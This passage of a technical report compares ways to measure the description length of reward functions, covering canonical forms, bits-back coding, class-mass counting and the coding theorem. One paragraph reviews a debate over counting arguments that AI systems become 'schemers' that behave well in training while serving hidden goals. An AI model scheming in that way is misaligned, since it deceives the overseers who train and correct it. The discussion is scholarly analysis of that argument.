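S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ a state that can follow s′. Shaping still cancels, but the result may lie outside the class. One example is a corridor of three cells where the agent can step left or right, a step into a wall leaves it in place, and episodes never end. The reward is 1 when the agent's next cell is the last one and 0 otherwise. Because this reward depends only on where a step ends, the two discounted terms cancel, leaving R minus the average reward available in the current cell. If both actions are equally likely, the result is 0 for either action in the first cell, and −0.5 for left and 0.5 for right in the other two.

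Under the original reward, moving back and forth between the first two cells forever is as good as staying in the first, since both earn nothing. Under the DARD form, moving back and forth loses 0.5 on every other step. The two rewards rank policies differently, so the canonical-form rule cannot use DARD. The general reason, according to Skalse and colleagues, is that the last term depends on s and s′ jointly in a way that no potential can. They add that applying the transformation twice may give a different result from applying it once.

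Their own proposal includes a form called value-adjusted levelling, or VAL:

VAL(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)].

S′ follows the true dynamics, and V^π(s) is the expected return from s under a reference policy π that the observer chooses. Levelling removes shaping and S′-redistribution, so levelling and then rescaling gives one standard reward for each ordering class.

### Distances tolerate errors that lengths do not

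These forms were designed to measure how far apart two rewards are. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents all three methods as distance metrics. A developer can put a learned reward and a known true one in standard form and compare them without training an agent on either.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well distances between rewards in standard form track regret, the return that an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for levelling. Changing the norm raised the correlation for levelling to 0.873 in one case and cut it for EPIC's form to 0.052 in another. These results are good evidence for using levelling to compare rewards, but a form that works well for this can still be very long.

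An approximate standard form may be enough to rank rewards by distance. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated levelling by sampling. They estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward and a shaped copy of itself, although the true distance is 0. Their estimated distances to the other test rewards were still larger, and in the expected order. But a description of the estimated form would have to include the sampling noise, so two members of the same class would get different lengths.

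Missing data cause the same problem. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, took a constant reward in a world with eight states, shaped it at random 1,000 times and computed EPIC's form for one step each time. With every transition available, the result was always the same. With about 33% of transitions missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with about 77% missing it was 7.36. Their own form, SRRD, has eight terms to EPIC's four. It is more stable when data are missing because it takes most of its averages over next states that actually follow in the data.

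EPIC also has limits as a guide to training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) follows four methods that redesign rewards for simulated control tasks over several rounds. Closeness to the reference reward under EPIC did not predict an agent's benchmark score, with a correlation of −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other.

### Why levelling gives the advantage function

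Let Q^π(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. By definition,

Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)].

Levelling subtracts V^π(s) from exactly this quantity, so

VAL(R)(s, a, s′) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

The right-hand side is the advantage function of π, which measures how much better or worse action a is than following π from the start. Every member of the class has the same form because shaping with Φ lowers both terms by Φ(s), and S′-redistribution affects neither.

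*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives another way to pick out the same reward. It fixes the average reward under a reference policy π in each state and proves that only one reward in the class satisfies this condition. If the average is zero everywhere, that reward is the advantage function, because V^π is then zero in every state and levelling changes nothing.

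For the three-cell corridor, let γ be 0.9 and let the reference policy choose left and right with equal probability. The values satisfy

V₁ = 0.45V₁ + 0.45V₂,
V₂ = 0.45V₁ + 0.5 + 0.45V₃,
V₃ = 0.45V₂ + 0.5 + 0.45V₃,

which gives V₁ ≈ 2.821, V₂ ≈ 3.448 and V₃ ≈ 3.730. The advantage of stepping right from the first cell is 0.9 × 3.448 − 2.821, or about 0.282. Stepping left from there gives 0.9 × 2.821 − 2.821, or about −0.282. The advantages in the second cell are ±0.909 and in the third ±0.627.

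The table also shows other standard forms of the same goal, all equivalent to the goal reward in this corridor. The least-squares form is the member of the class with the smallest sum of squares over the six possible steps.

| | Goal reward | EPIC, uniform | Levelling, random policy | Levelling, always left | Levelling, always right | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, left | 0 | −0.333 | −0.282 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.347 |
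| Cell 1, right | 0 | −0.333 | 0.282 | 0 | 0 | −0.312 |
| Cell 2, left | 0 | −0.333 | −0.909 | 0 | −1.9 | −0.385 |
| Cell 2, right | 1 | 0.667 | 0.909 | 1 | 0 | 0.219 |
| Cell 3, left | 0 | −0.333 | −0.627 | 0 | −1 | 0.128 |
| Cell 3, right | 1 | 0.667 | 0.627 | 1 | 0 | 0.697 |
| *Sum of squares* | 2 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 2 | 5.42 | 0.92 |
| *Bits as a table* | 14 | 21 | 42 | 14 | 42 | 91 |

### Long as a table, short as a formula

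The last row uses a simple table language. A description begins with w ones and a zero, which fix the width of the entries. Six whole numbers follow, one for each step, each with a sign bit and w further bits, so the total is 7(w + 1) bits. The goal reward needs only w = 1, so it takes 14 bits. No reward in the class takes fewer, because w = 0 allows only zeros, so the shortest-member rule gives 14 bits. Levelling with the random policy gives ±90/319, ±290/319 and ±200/319, which rescale to ±9, ±29 and ±20 and need w = 5. If this is the standard form, the canonical-form rule gives 42 bits.

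The gap widens quickly as the corridor gets longer. With 100 cells there are 200 entries, so the goal reward takes 201 × 2 = 402 bits. In the levelled form, each extra cell multiplies the common denominator of the ratios between entries by at least 9, and the whole-number version has an entry of at least 9⁹⁸. That entry needs at least 311 bits. Since all entries have the same width, the table takes more than 62,000 bits. Rounding would shorten it, but the rounded reward would usually no longer belong to the class.

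Very little of this matters in a formula language. If the description may refer to the environment, the levelled form can be written as "the advantage, under a policy that picks both actions equally often, of the reward for reaching the last cell". This adds one fixed phrase to the description of the goal reward, however long the corridor is. The same reasoning limits how much longer any computable standard form can be than the shortest member. A table of the levelled form mostly records the consequences of the dynamics, so moving a wall may change many of its entries without changing the phrase.

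### The smallest reward in the class

One standard form is also the simplest member of its class, if simplicity means a small sum of squares. Jenner and colleagues derive it by analogy with vector calculus. They define the divergence of a reward at a state as the weighted total of the rewards on steps out of that state, minus γ times the weighted total on steps into it, all divided by a weight for the state. They prove that each class of rewards related by shaping contains exactly one reward with zero divergence at every state, and that this reward has the smallest weighted sum of squares in the class. In the corridor's least-squares column, the two steps out of the first cell total −0.659 and the steps into it total −0.732. Since 0.9 times −0.732 is also −0.659, the divergence there is zero.

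Skalse and colleagues prove a matching result that covers S′-redistribution as well: for any weighted L2 norm (the square root of a weighted sum of squares), a minimal canonicalisation function exists and is unique. The proof is Pythagoras' theorem in many dimensions. The changes that shaping and S′-redistribution can make to a reward form a flat subspace. Any reward R splits into a part inside this subspace and a part R⊥ at right angles to it, and every member of R's class is R⊥ plus some vector Y from the subspace. Hence

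‖R⊥ + Y‖² = ‖R⊥‖² + ‖Y‖²,

which is smallest only when Y is zero.

If an observer measures complexity by this norm and the scale is fixed, the shortest-member and canonical-form rules agree on the complexity of every class. But a reward with a small norm can have a long description. In the corridor, the least-squares form has the lowest sum of squares but by far the longest table. Squaring penalises one large entry more than several small ones, so minimising the sum spreads the reward over all six steps. Rescaled to whole numbers, the entries are −1710, −1539, −1900, 1081, 629 and 3439.

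The observer also has to choose the weights. Jenner and colleagues think equal weights are arguably natural when there are finitely many states. In a continuous world, though, a uniform density depends on how the observer parameterises the states, for example by speed or by its logarithm.

### How much depends on the choice of form

The argument for the canonical-form rule is that each goal has only one canonical form. Two observers who start from rewards that differ only by shaping therefore arrive at the same reward and the same length. They can also tell whether two agents have equivalent goals by comparing the canonical forms entry by entry. Comparing the lengths of the shortest descriptions would not show this, because two unrelated goals can easily have shortest descriptions of equal length.

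The standard form is also computable. Levelling in a finite world requires only solving a system of linear equations, one per state, while Jenner and Gleave's search depends on a cost function and an optimiser. This advantage shrinks in large worlds. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating a value function can take about as much computation as learning a policy, which direct comparisons of rewards were supposed to avoid. Exact lengths can still be computed only in languages more restricted than a universal one.

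The main objection is that the choice of form is arbitrary and can give a simple goal a long description. In the corridor, the same goal takes between 14 and 91 bits, depending on the form. Changing only the reference policy for levelling reduces the length from 42 bits to 14. If the reference policy always goes left, it earns nothing from any cell, so its value function is zero and levelling leaves the designer's sparse reward unchanged.

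The choice of reference policy can also create differences between goals. Consider a second reward for the corridor, which is 1 for every step right and −1 for every step left. It has the same optimal actions as the goal reward, and its shortest description in the table language also takes 14 bits. Its average under the random policy is already zero in every cell, so levelling does not change it and its standard form takes 14 bits too. An observer who uses the random policy would conclude that going right is a third as complex a goal as reaching the last cell. With the always-left policy as the reference, both standard forms take 14 bits.

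The reference could instead be an optimal policy, which might seem less arbitrary. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) studies algorithms that adjust a reward step by step, without altering the original problem, until an agent that looks only at the immediate reward acts optimally. Levelling with an optimal policy achieves this in one step, since the result is 0 for optimal actions and negative for all others. In the corridor, where the optimal policy is always to go right, this form takes 42 bits. It is not linear in R, because the optimal policy changes with the reward, but its length can still be measured.

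Economists who infer preferences from choices face the same problem, and they often use what they know about the particular case to solve it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) gives the example of an outside option, such as doing nothing, to which an analyst may reasonably assign zero immediate reward. This is levelling with "always take the outside option" as the reference policy. It works well where such an option exists, but many environments, such as a maze with four moves, have no obvious default.

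An observer who picks the standard form after seeing the reward must also count the bits that specify the choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows the average reward in each state to be any chosen function g of the states, not just zero. Any reward r(s, a) in the class can therefore be the standard form, because the observer can set g to the averages of r. In the corridor, naming one of the eight deterministic reference policies takes 3 bits, which brings the total for the always-left form to 17 bits. That is still far below 42, but with enough freedom of this kind the rule becomes a search for the shortest member again.

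The same work notes that the choice of standard form makes no difference when comparing the values of policies under fixed dynamics and a fixed discount. It does affect how we interpret the structure of the reward, which in this sense includes its description length.

Some standard forms avoid the choice altogether, but they describe only the behaviour. For the optimal-policy class, the copying reward is always available. A closely similar form exists for agents that are not perfectly optimal but follow a softmax rule, under which they choose better actions with higher probability. Van der Laan and colleagues show that one reward that explains such an agent is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability with which it takes each action. Every reward that produces the same behaviour under this rule leads to the same log π, so log π meets both requirements for a standard form. But like the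 copying reward, it is about as long as the policy itself.

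## Counting how many encodings a class has

The shortest-member and canonical-form rules each measure one description of a goal. The class-mass rule counts every description, which can reverse the order of two goals. Suppose one class has a single description of 10 bits and another has 64 descriptions of 14 bits each. (Calculations in this section without a cited source are original to this report.) The shortest-member rule gives the first class 10 bits and the second 14. The class-mass rule also gives the first class 10 bits, but it gives the second only 8, because the second class's weights add up to 64 × 2⁻¹⁴, or 2⁻⁸. In a universal language the coding theorem limits the size of such reversals, but in a narrow language they can be very large.

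One argument for the lower figure is that if coin tosses pick the description, they produce a goal from the second class four times as often as the goal with the 10-bit description. The other argument is about communication and doesn't depend on goals coming from coin tosses.

### Getting bits back

A sender who wants to communicate the second goal can use any of the 64 descriptions. The sender numbers them from 0 to 63, takes the next six bits of some unrelated message, and transmits the description with that number. The receiver decodes the goal, lists the same 64 descriptions, and recovers the six bits from the number of the one that arrived. The transmission took 14 bits, but six of them carried part of a message the sender had to send anyway, so the goal itself required 8.

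This technique is bits-back coding. It also works when the descriptions have different lengths. The sender then chooses description p with probability q(p) = 2^(−ℓ(p))/Z, where Z is the total weight of the class. The choice of p carries log₂(1/q(p)) bits of the other message, which equals ℓ(p) + log₂ Z. Subtracting this from the length ℓ(p) leaves

−log₂ Z = K_mass.

In the earlier made-up class with descriptions of 5, 6, 6 and 8 bits, the average transmission takes 5.65 bits and carries 1.73 bits of the other message, so the net length is about 3.9 bits. Choosing all four descriptions equally often would raise the net length to 6.25 − 2 = 4.25 bits.

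Honkela and Valpola's *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (2004) traces the idea to Wallace in 1990. The phrase "bits back" appears in Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). They wanted to measure how much information a trained network's weights contain when the exact values don't matter much. In their scheme, training gives each weight a bell-shaped distribution Q instead of a single value. The sender uses random bits to pick a precise value from Q and encodes it using another distribution, P, that the receiver already knows. Encoding such a precise value takes many bits. But the receiver also gets the network's errors on the training examples, so it can reconstruct the correct outputs, rerun the learning algorithm, recover Q and work out which random bits the sender used.

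After these bits are subtracted, a weight takes the average of log₂(Q/P) bits. If both distributions are centred on zero and P has a standard deviation of 1, a weight with a standard deviation of 0.01 takes 5.9 bits, whereas one with a standard deviation of 0.5 takes less than half a bit. Rewards work similarly. Suppose that, in a language for the four-cell grid, each description specifies the goal and then uses eight bits for a penalty for bumping into walls, from 0 to 255. All 256 descriptions belong to the same optimal-policy class, so the class-mass rule subtracts the eight bits. It doesn't subtract them for the ordering class, because changing the penalty changes that class.

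A more recent application resembles equivalent rewards even more closely. In some neural networks, rotating the weights in one layer and undoing the rotation in the next leaves the output unchanged. He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2024), in *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs*, give the code length of a class of equivalent weights as minus log₂ of the summed probabilities of its members. If all members are equally probable, this saves log₂ of the number of members, in bits. They tested the method on language models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, which they had first pruned with a technique that creates the necessary symmetry. Bits-back coding reduced storage by another 3–5% with almost no effect on performance. A simplified calculation had predicted about 10%, but it left out the large input and output layers, which the method does not compress. *Data Compression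 with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) cites savings of up to 5–7% from this method.

The receiver can only identify a random rotation relative to some reference, so He and colleagues first rotate each network to a standard orientation. Their method therefore needs a canonical form, but doesn't use its length to measure complexity. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (2026) uses symmetry in a way closer to the shortest-member rule. It reorders neurons so that the weights in one layer help to predict those in another. Like rotation, this reordering leaves the network's output unchanged.

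For a shaping class, counting every encoding can give a much lower complexity than taking the shortest one. The earlier descriptions for the ten-by-ten grid use 799 bits, seven for the goal cell and 792 for an arbitrary potential. In a language that allows only these descriptions, the shortest-member rule gives 799 bits for every goal. But each class has 2⁷⁹² descriptions, so its total weight is 2⁷⁹² × 2⁻⁷⁹⁹, or 2⁻⁷, and the class-mass rule gives 7 bits. The other 792 bits can carry an unrelated message, because changing the potential doesn't change the goal.

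### Adding up the goals that fit

Orseau and colleagues built a measure of agency on a sum of this kind. For each goal u, they calculate the probability π_u that an agent pursuing it would take the observed actions. The agent is imperfect: it chooses one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. They then combine the goals:

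M_g(actions) = Σ w_u π_u(actions), with the sum over all goals u.

A second mixture, M_d, treats the system as a "device" that reacts to its immediate surroundings. If both views start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g/(M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each of the four possible goals was to reach a different balloon, and the goals had equal weights. The devices could react only to what was directly ahead and to their own last move. The table shows how many bits it takes to encode the observed moves under each view, converted from the natural logarithms they report.

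| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | under 0.001 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | 0.999 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 | over 0.999 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 93.0 | 43.7 | over 0.999 |
| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 | 0.08 |

The fourth row uses a version of the agent mixture that lets the goal change along the way. With a fixed goal, the agent view needs 132.9 bits, which is more than the device view needs. In the last row, both views need more than the 200 bits that a plain list of moves would take, so neither explains anything.

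Using a sum instead of the best single goal makes little difference here. The sum is at least as large as any of its terms, so the code length is at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits longer than if the observer knew the right balloon in advance. The four goals are also not equivalent to each other, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a class has many members. With equal weights, the result would depend on how the observer compiled the list. Adding nine shaped copies of one balloon's reward would raise that goal's share of the weight from 1/4 to 10/13. Weights based on length reduce this problem to some extent, because each copy's weight shrinks with the length of its own description.

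The exact formula for length-based weights also matters. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computation time, but note that this would give agents an unfair advantage because the penalty wouldn't count their planning. To compensate, they suggest giving a goal of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ), which makes the number of encodings matter less. The single 10-bit description now has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, while the 64 descriptions of 14 bits have a total weight of 64 × 2⁻²⁸, or 2⁻²², so the goal with one short description is again the simpler one.

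Duplicate utility functions do not affect the measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. When the utility function is unknown, the measure uses whichever function in a given set best predicts the behaviour, and a second copy of that function predicts it no better.

### Drawing rewards at random

Any list of known encodings gives an upper bound on K_mass, since further encodings can only lower it. But the full sum is usually out of reach. Xu and Rivera estimate a related quantity by sampling. They compare three ways of producing a policy:

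- **uniform policy sampling**, which picks an action at random in every state
- **uniform reward sampling**, which gives every transition an independent random reward between −1 and 1 and then picks a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for the result
- **uniform sparse sampling**, which does the same but gives rewards to only k randomly chosen transitions and sets the rest to about zero.

The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods, for example

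G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward) / P(π₀ | random policy).

If the sampled policies are exactly optimal, the numerator is the share of rewards that make π₀ optimal, with ties divided among the optimal policies. This is the mass of an optimal-policy class, except that rewards are weighted uniformly instead of by description length.

A small tree shows how the ratio behaves. At the root, the left move leads to a single leaf, and the right move leads to a node with three leaves. Each leaf's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and there is no discounting. A policy specifies a move at the root and a move at the node, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 policies, each with probability 1/6 under uniform policy sampling.

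Each of the four leaves is equally likely to have the highest reward. A policy that goes right to a particular leaf is optimal when that leaf is the best of the four, so its probability is 1/4. The left leaf is also best with probability 1/4, but three policies go left, one for each choice at the node that they never reach. Each of the three node leaves is equally likely to be the best at the node, so each of these policies has probability 1/12. The ratios are therefore

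(1/4)/(1/6) = 1.5 for going right, and (1/12)/(1/6) = 0.5 for going left.

The class of rewards for a right-going policy takes 2 bits, and the class for a left-going policy takes about 3.6 bits. Naming one of the six policies directly takes about 2.6 bits.

Going right scores higher because it keeps more options open. Turner and co-authors describe this pattern in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Xu and Rivera name as a major inspiration. According to Xu and Rivera, the paper defines a state's power as roughly the best return an agent can get from it, averaged over many possible rewards. If leaf rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, the best of three leaves averages 0.5, whereas a single leaf averages 0. A high ratio may therefore reflect the shape of the tree more than anything about the agent. A policy that goes left because the left leaf is its goal scores only 0.5.

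In larger worlds, Xu and Rivera can't calculate the ratio directly. Instead, they generate equal numbers of policies by two of the methods and train a classifier to guess which method produced each one. If the classifier assigns a policy probability p of coming from a random reward, Bayes' rule gives

G(π₀) = p/(1 − p).

In the tree, a perfect classifier would assign 0.6 to a right-going policy and 1/3 to a left-going one, which again gives ratios of 1.5 and 0.5. The method has trouble with extreme ratios. The corner goal in the ten-by-ten grid saved 110 bits, which corresponds to a ratio of 2¹¹⁰, so p would have to be within about 2⁻¹¹⁰ of 1. Xu and Rivera anticipate this problem and suggest multiplying together several less extreme ratios, such as one comparing sparse with uniform rewards and another comparing uniform rewards with random policies.

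The main test used 10,000 random deterministic worlds with ten states, four actions and a discount of 0.9, in which every state had an action that stayed put. Half of the policies were optimal for random rewards and half were random. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state forever, followed by how many other states it could reach directly from the states it visited. Policies that stayed put less often and could reach more states directly were more likely to come from the optimal half. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04. The classifiers could not reliably tell policies for sparse rewards from policies for uniform ones.

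Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 rewards in worlds with fully random transitions, and the optimal policies looked almost uniformly distributed. The most common one appeared only one to three times, even when the rewards were sparse. However, this is a weak test. If those worlds also had ten states and four actions, there were 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible policies. A uniform distribution would then produce about 48 pairs of draws with the same policy. If half of the policies had a ratio of 1.5 and half a ratio of 0.5, there would be about 60 such pairs, and the most common policy would still appear only two or three times.

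It is also unclear whether the classifiers measure the ratio in more complex tasks. In a simulated taxi task, Xu and Rivera took trained policies and randomly replaced about half of the actions that kept the taxi in place. The classifiers rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. When they instead altered 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings hardly changed. Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers were mostly detecting how often a policy stays in place.

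Xu and Rivera use sparsity as a proxy for simplicity because specifying rewards for a few transitions takes less effort than specifying them for all. That is true in a language that lists non-zero rewards one by one, but not in one that can express the step penalty as a formula. They describe sparsity as a simplification of a more general preference for simple rewards, and suggest that future work could replace sparsity with compressibility.

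### The choice of measure

The most serious difficulty with counting is that the result depends on how the observer distributes probability over rewards. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a 2026 post, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate this. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle has no definite value until we specify how to draw the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random.

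The same thing happens in the tree:

| How the rewards arise | Ratio for going right | Ratio for going left |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rewards on all four leaves | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, uniform from −1 to 1, with a discount of 0.9 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| A random reward from −1 to 1 on one leaf, exactly 0 on the others | 1.375 | 0.625 |
| The same, but tiny random rewards on the others | 1.5 | 0.5 |
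| A coin picks left or right, then one leaf on that side gets a reward of 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in how they handle ties, but this technical detail determines whether sparse rewards favour going left more than dense ones do. In the last row, the advantage of going right disappears. The baseline also matters, because going left and going right would also score the same in the first row if the observer compared the four possible paths instead of the six policies.

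If the weights come from description lengths, the choice of language plays the same role. A language that uses two bits for each leaf gives all four the same weight, as in the first row. A language that first specifies the side of the tree uses one bit for the left leaf and an average of more than two for the other three. A uniform distribution over rewards amounts to another choice of language, so it is no more neutral than these two, and it gives almost all of the weight to rewards that look like noise.

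Padding programs with instructions that do nothing is less of a problem than it seems. Longer programs weigh less, and in a simple language the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose there are 16 instructions of four bits each, including one that does nothing and one that ends the program. A program with m useful instructions, counting the last, has a weight of 16^(−m). Any number of idle instructions can precede each useful one, which multiplies the weight by 1 + 1/16 + 1/256 + …, or 16/15, each time. The program and all its padded versions together weigh

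16^(−m) × (16/15)^m = 15^(−m).

The program would have exactly this weight if the language had no idle instruction and divided its weight equally among the other 15. Counting padded versions therefore only restores the weight that the idle instruction took up. For a program of 100 instructions, it lowers the measured complexity from 400 bits to about 391. A language can still favour a goal by having many short synonyms for it, but a single very short name can skew the shortest-member rule just as easily.

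Whether counting can show which goals a system is likely to have is more controversial. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticise the argument that AI systems will probably become "schemers", which behave well in training to serve hidden goals, because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. They point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Of all the functions that correctly answer 992 four-digit addition problems, almost none answer most of the other problems correctly, yet networks trained on those 992 do learn to add. They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility and gives contradictory results depending on how one divides the possibilities up. Commenters replied that one should count settings of a network's weights instead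 of functions, which does predict generalisation because many more settings implement a simple function than a complicated one. One of them called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", since a short specification leaves more bits free to take any value. This reply defends weighted counting against the addition example, but it doesn't show which weighting describes real training, and Belrose and Pope argue that calling likely outcomes "simple" adds no evidence. The objection therefore applies to anyone who reads 2^(−K_mass) as the probability that training produces a goal. It doesn't affect the sender's calculation, which concerns the chosen language and holds however the agent came to have its goal.

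## When the three rules give the same answer, and when they cannot

The class-mass and shortest-member rules usually give similar results in a universal language, because many long programs for the same object guarantee that a short one exists. This is the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974. (As before, derivations and examples without a cited source are original to this report.)

### Many long programs imply a short one

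Let x be a finite object, such as a table of rewards, and let m(x) be the probability that random coin tosses produce a program for x. This is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p that print x. The coding theorem is

K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an amount that stays below a fixed constant, whatever x is. Half of it is the earlier inequality K_mass ≤ K_min, applied to a single object. Banerjee (2026), in *A Geometric Coding Theorem*, puts the key to the other half in words. If k programs of length n print x, then some program of about n − log₂ k bits prints it too.

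To see why, suppose that x has 64 programs of 14 bits. There are only 2¹⁴ strings of 14 bits, so at most 2¹⁴/64 = 256 objects can have 64 programs of this length. A program can run all 14-bit programs in parallel and add each object to a list once 64 of them have produced it. The position of x on this list can be given in 14 − log₂ 64 = 8 bits. The short program consists of these 8 bits and fixed instructions for making the list.

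Those instructions also have to contain the numbers 14 and 64, and the corresponding numbers for longer programs would take more bits. The full proof avoids this by handling all lengths at once. A machine runs every program in parallel and keeps a running total of the weight found for each object. Whenever the total for x reaches a new power of two, 2^(−j), the machine reserves a code word of j + 1 bits for x. The code words for x have a combined weight of at most m(x), so all the code words together weigh at most 1, and the Kraft inequality guarantees that there is room for them. The shortest one for x has at most −log₂ m(x) + 2 bits. We don't need to know when the search is complete, because reserved code words stay valid.

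Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a more general version. A distribution f is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising estimates of f(x) that converge to the true value, even if nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. For every such f whose probabilities total at most 1,

K(x) ≤ −log₂ f(x) + K(f) + O(1).

A distribution of this kind can therefore give an object much more probability than 2^(−K(x)) only if the distribution is itself complicated.

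### From one reward to a whole class

Now suppose that a program s turns every reward in a class into the same standard form x, and that different classes have different standard forms. If p is the shortest description of any member, then running p and applying s to the result prints x. Hence

K_can ≤ K_min + c_s,

where c_s is the length of s plus a few instructions to join the two programs.

For the class-mass rule, let f(x) be the total weight of all descriptions of all rewards whose standard form is x. Each description belongs to only one class, so by the Kraft inequality these totals add up to at most 1. A program can approximate f(x) from below by running all descriptions in parallel, applying s to each reward that appears and adding up the weights. This makes f lower semicomputable, and K(f) is at most a constant more than the length of s. Since −log₂ f(x) is K_mass by definition,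 the general version of the coding theorem gives

K_can ≤ K_mass + c,

where c depends on s and the language but not on the class. We already know that K_mass ≤ K_min ≤ K_can, so all three numbers lie within c bits of one another.

In the earlier language that added an arbitrary potential to every goal in the ten-by-ten grid, the shortest-member rule gave 799 bits and the class-mass rule gave 7 bits. A universal language can't have a gap this large, because a short program can remove the potential and leave a description of 7 bits plus a constant.

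The bound also means that if goal A is more than c bits simpler than goal B under any one of the rules, A is simpler than B under the other two.

This argument has five conditions:

- The rewards are finite tables of fractions. A program can tell whether two fractions are equal, but if it can only approximate two values, they may agree to a million digits and still differ in the next one.
- A program can compute the standard form. For the ordering class, it can level the reward and rescale the result to whole numbers. For the shaping class, it can rescale the least-squares form in the same way. For the optimal-policy class, it can use the copying reward. If the discount and the transition probabilities are also fractions, all of this is exact arithmetic.
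- The description may use the environment free of charge. Otherwise s has to contain whatever it needs to know about the environment. If the walls of a maze take 1,000 bits to describe, the levelled form of a simple goal may depend on all of them, and so take up to about 1,000 bits more than the shortest member.
- The language is universal, so it can express both s and the search through all programs.
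- Computation is free, however long the search takes.

Supplying the environment does not weaken the theorem. *The Outlier Theorem Revisited* (Epstein, 2022) states it in a conditional form, in which every program receives the same extra input.

In Banerjee's theorem, many symmetries encode the same string, much as many rewards express the same goal. A symmetry here is a computable one-to-one rearrangement of all binary strings, and it encodes a string x if x is the only string it leaves in place. Banerjee proves that, for a given group of symmetries, the probability of drawing one that encodes x matches 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor if some program, given any x, can produce one of the group's symmetries that encodes x. The group of all computable symmetries meets this condition, because a program can produce the symmetry that leaves x in place, swaps the empty string with the string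 that differs from x only in its last bit, and flips the last bit of every other string.

Both results need short programs that translate in two directions. For symmetries, a short program can always recover x from a symmetry by searching for the string that the symmetry leaves in place, so the condition concerns getting from x to a symmetry. For rewards, the standard form is already a member of the class, so the condition concerns getting from an arbitrary member to the standard form. Banerjee leaves open what happens in groups that lack the required program.

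### A goal as long as the policy

The agreement has an awkward consequence for the optimal-policy class. Let A be the list of optimal actions in every state of a known finite environment. The copying reward already showed that K_min is at most a constant above K(A). It is also at most a constant below, because a fixed program can turn any reward in the class into A by solving the environment. The other two rules follow:

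K_mass, K_min and K_can all equal K(A) + O(1).

If each state has a single optimal action, A is the policy. All three rules then assign the goal the same length as the policy, and stating the goal instead of the policy saves no more than the length of the program that solves the environment.

For a corner goal in a 100-by-100 grid, the count used for the ten-by-ten grid gives 19,998 bits for a plain list of moves and 9,815 for a description through the goal, a difference of 10,183 bits. But a direct description of the policy can also include a solver. If the solver takes 2,000 bits to write, or roughly 250 characters of code, this direct description takes at most 11,815 bits. Describing the policy through the goal therefore saves at most 2,000 bits, whatever the size of the grid.

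An observer who wants to use goals to compress behaviour in a known environment must therefore either penalise computation, as Kosoy does, or use a language that cannot express the solver.

The narrower classes can be much more complex than the policy, because they also specify how bad the wrong actions are. Suppose the penalty for bumping into a wall in the four-cell grid is a fraction with 1,000 random binary digits. The optimal actions are the same as before, but the gaps between action values determine the penalty. All three rules therefore give the ordering class roughly 1,000 bits or more, although the policy takes only a few.

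### Agreement under a bell-shaped distribution

The rules can also agree when complexity is measured without programs. Suppose an observer measures complexity with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over rewards, so that rewards with small values are more probable. If r is the list of all n reward values, its density is proportional to exp(−‖r‖²/2σ²), where ‖r‖² is the sum of the squared values and σ sets their typical size. A higher density means a lower complexity.

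Consider classes of rewards that differ by shaping alone, without rescaling. The vectors y that shaping can add form a flat subspace with d dimensions, one for each non-terminal state, so the classes are parallel flat sheets. Each member is the least-squares form r⊥ plus some y, and its sum of squares is ‖r⊥‖² + ‖y‖², as before. Its density is therefore proportional to

exp(−‖r⊥‖²/2σ²) × exp(−‖y‖²/2σ²).

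To get the mass of the class, we integrate over y. Only the second factor contains y, and its integral is (2πσ²)^(d/2) for every sheet, because parallel sheets have the same set of vectors y. The mass is therefore a fixed number times exp(−‖r⊥‖²/2σ²), and in bits the complexity is

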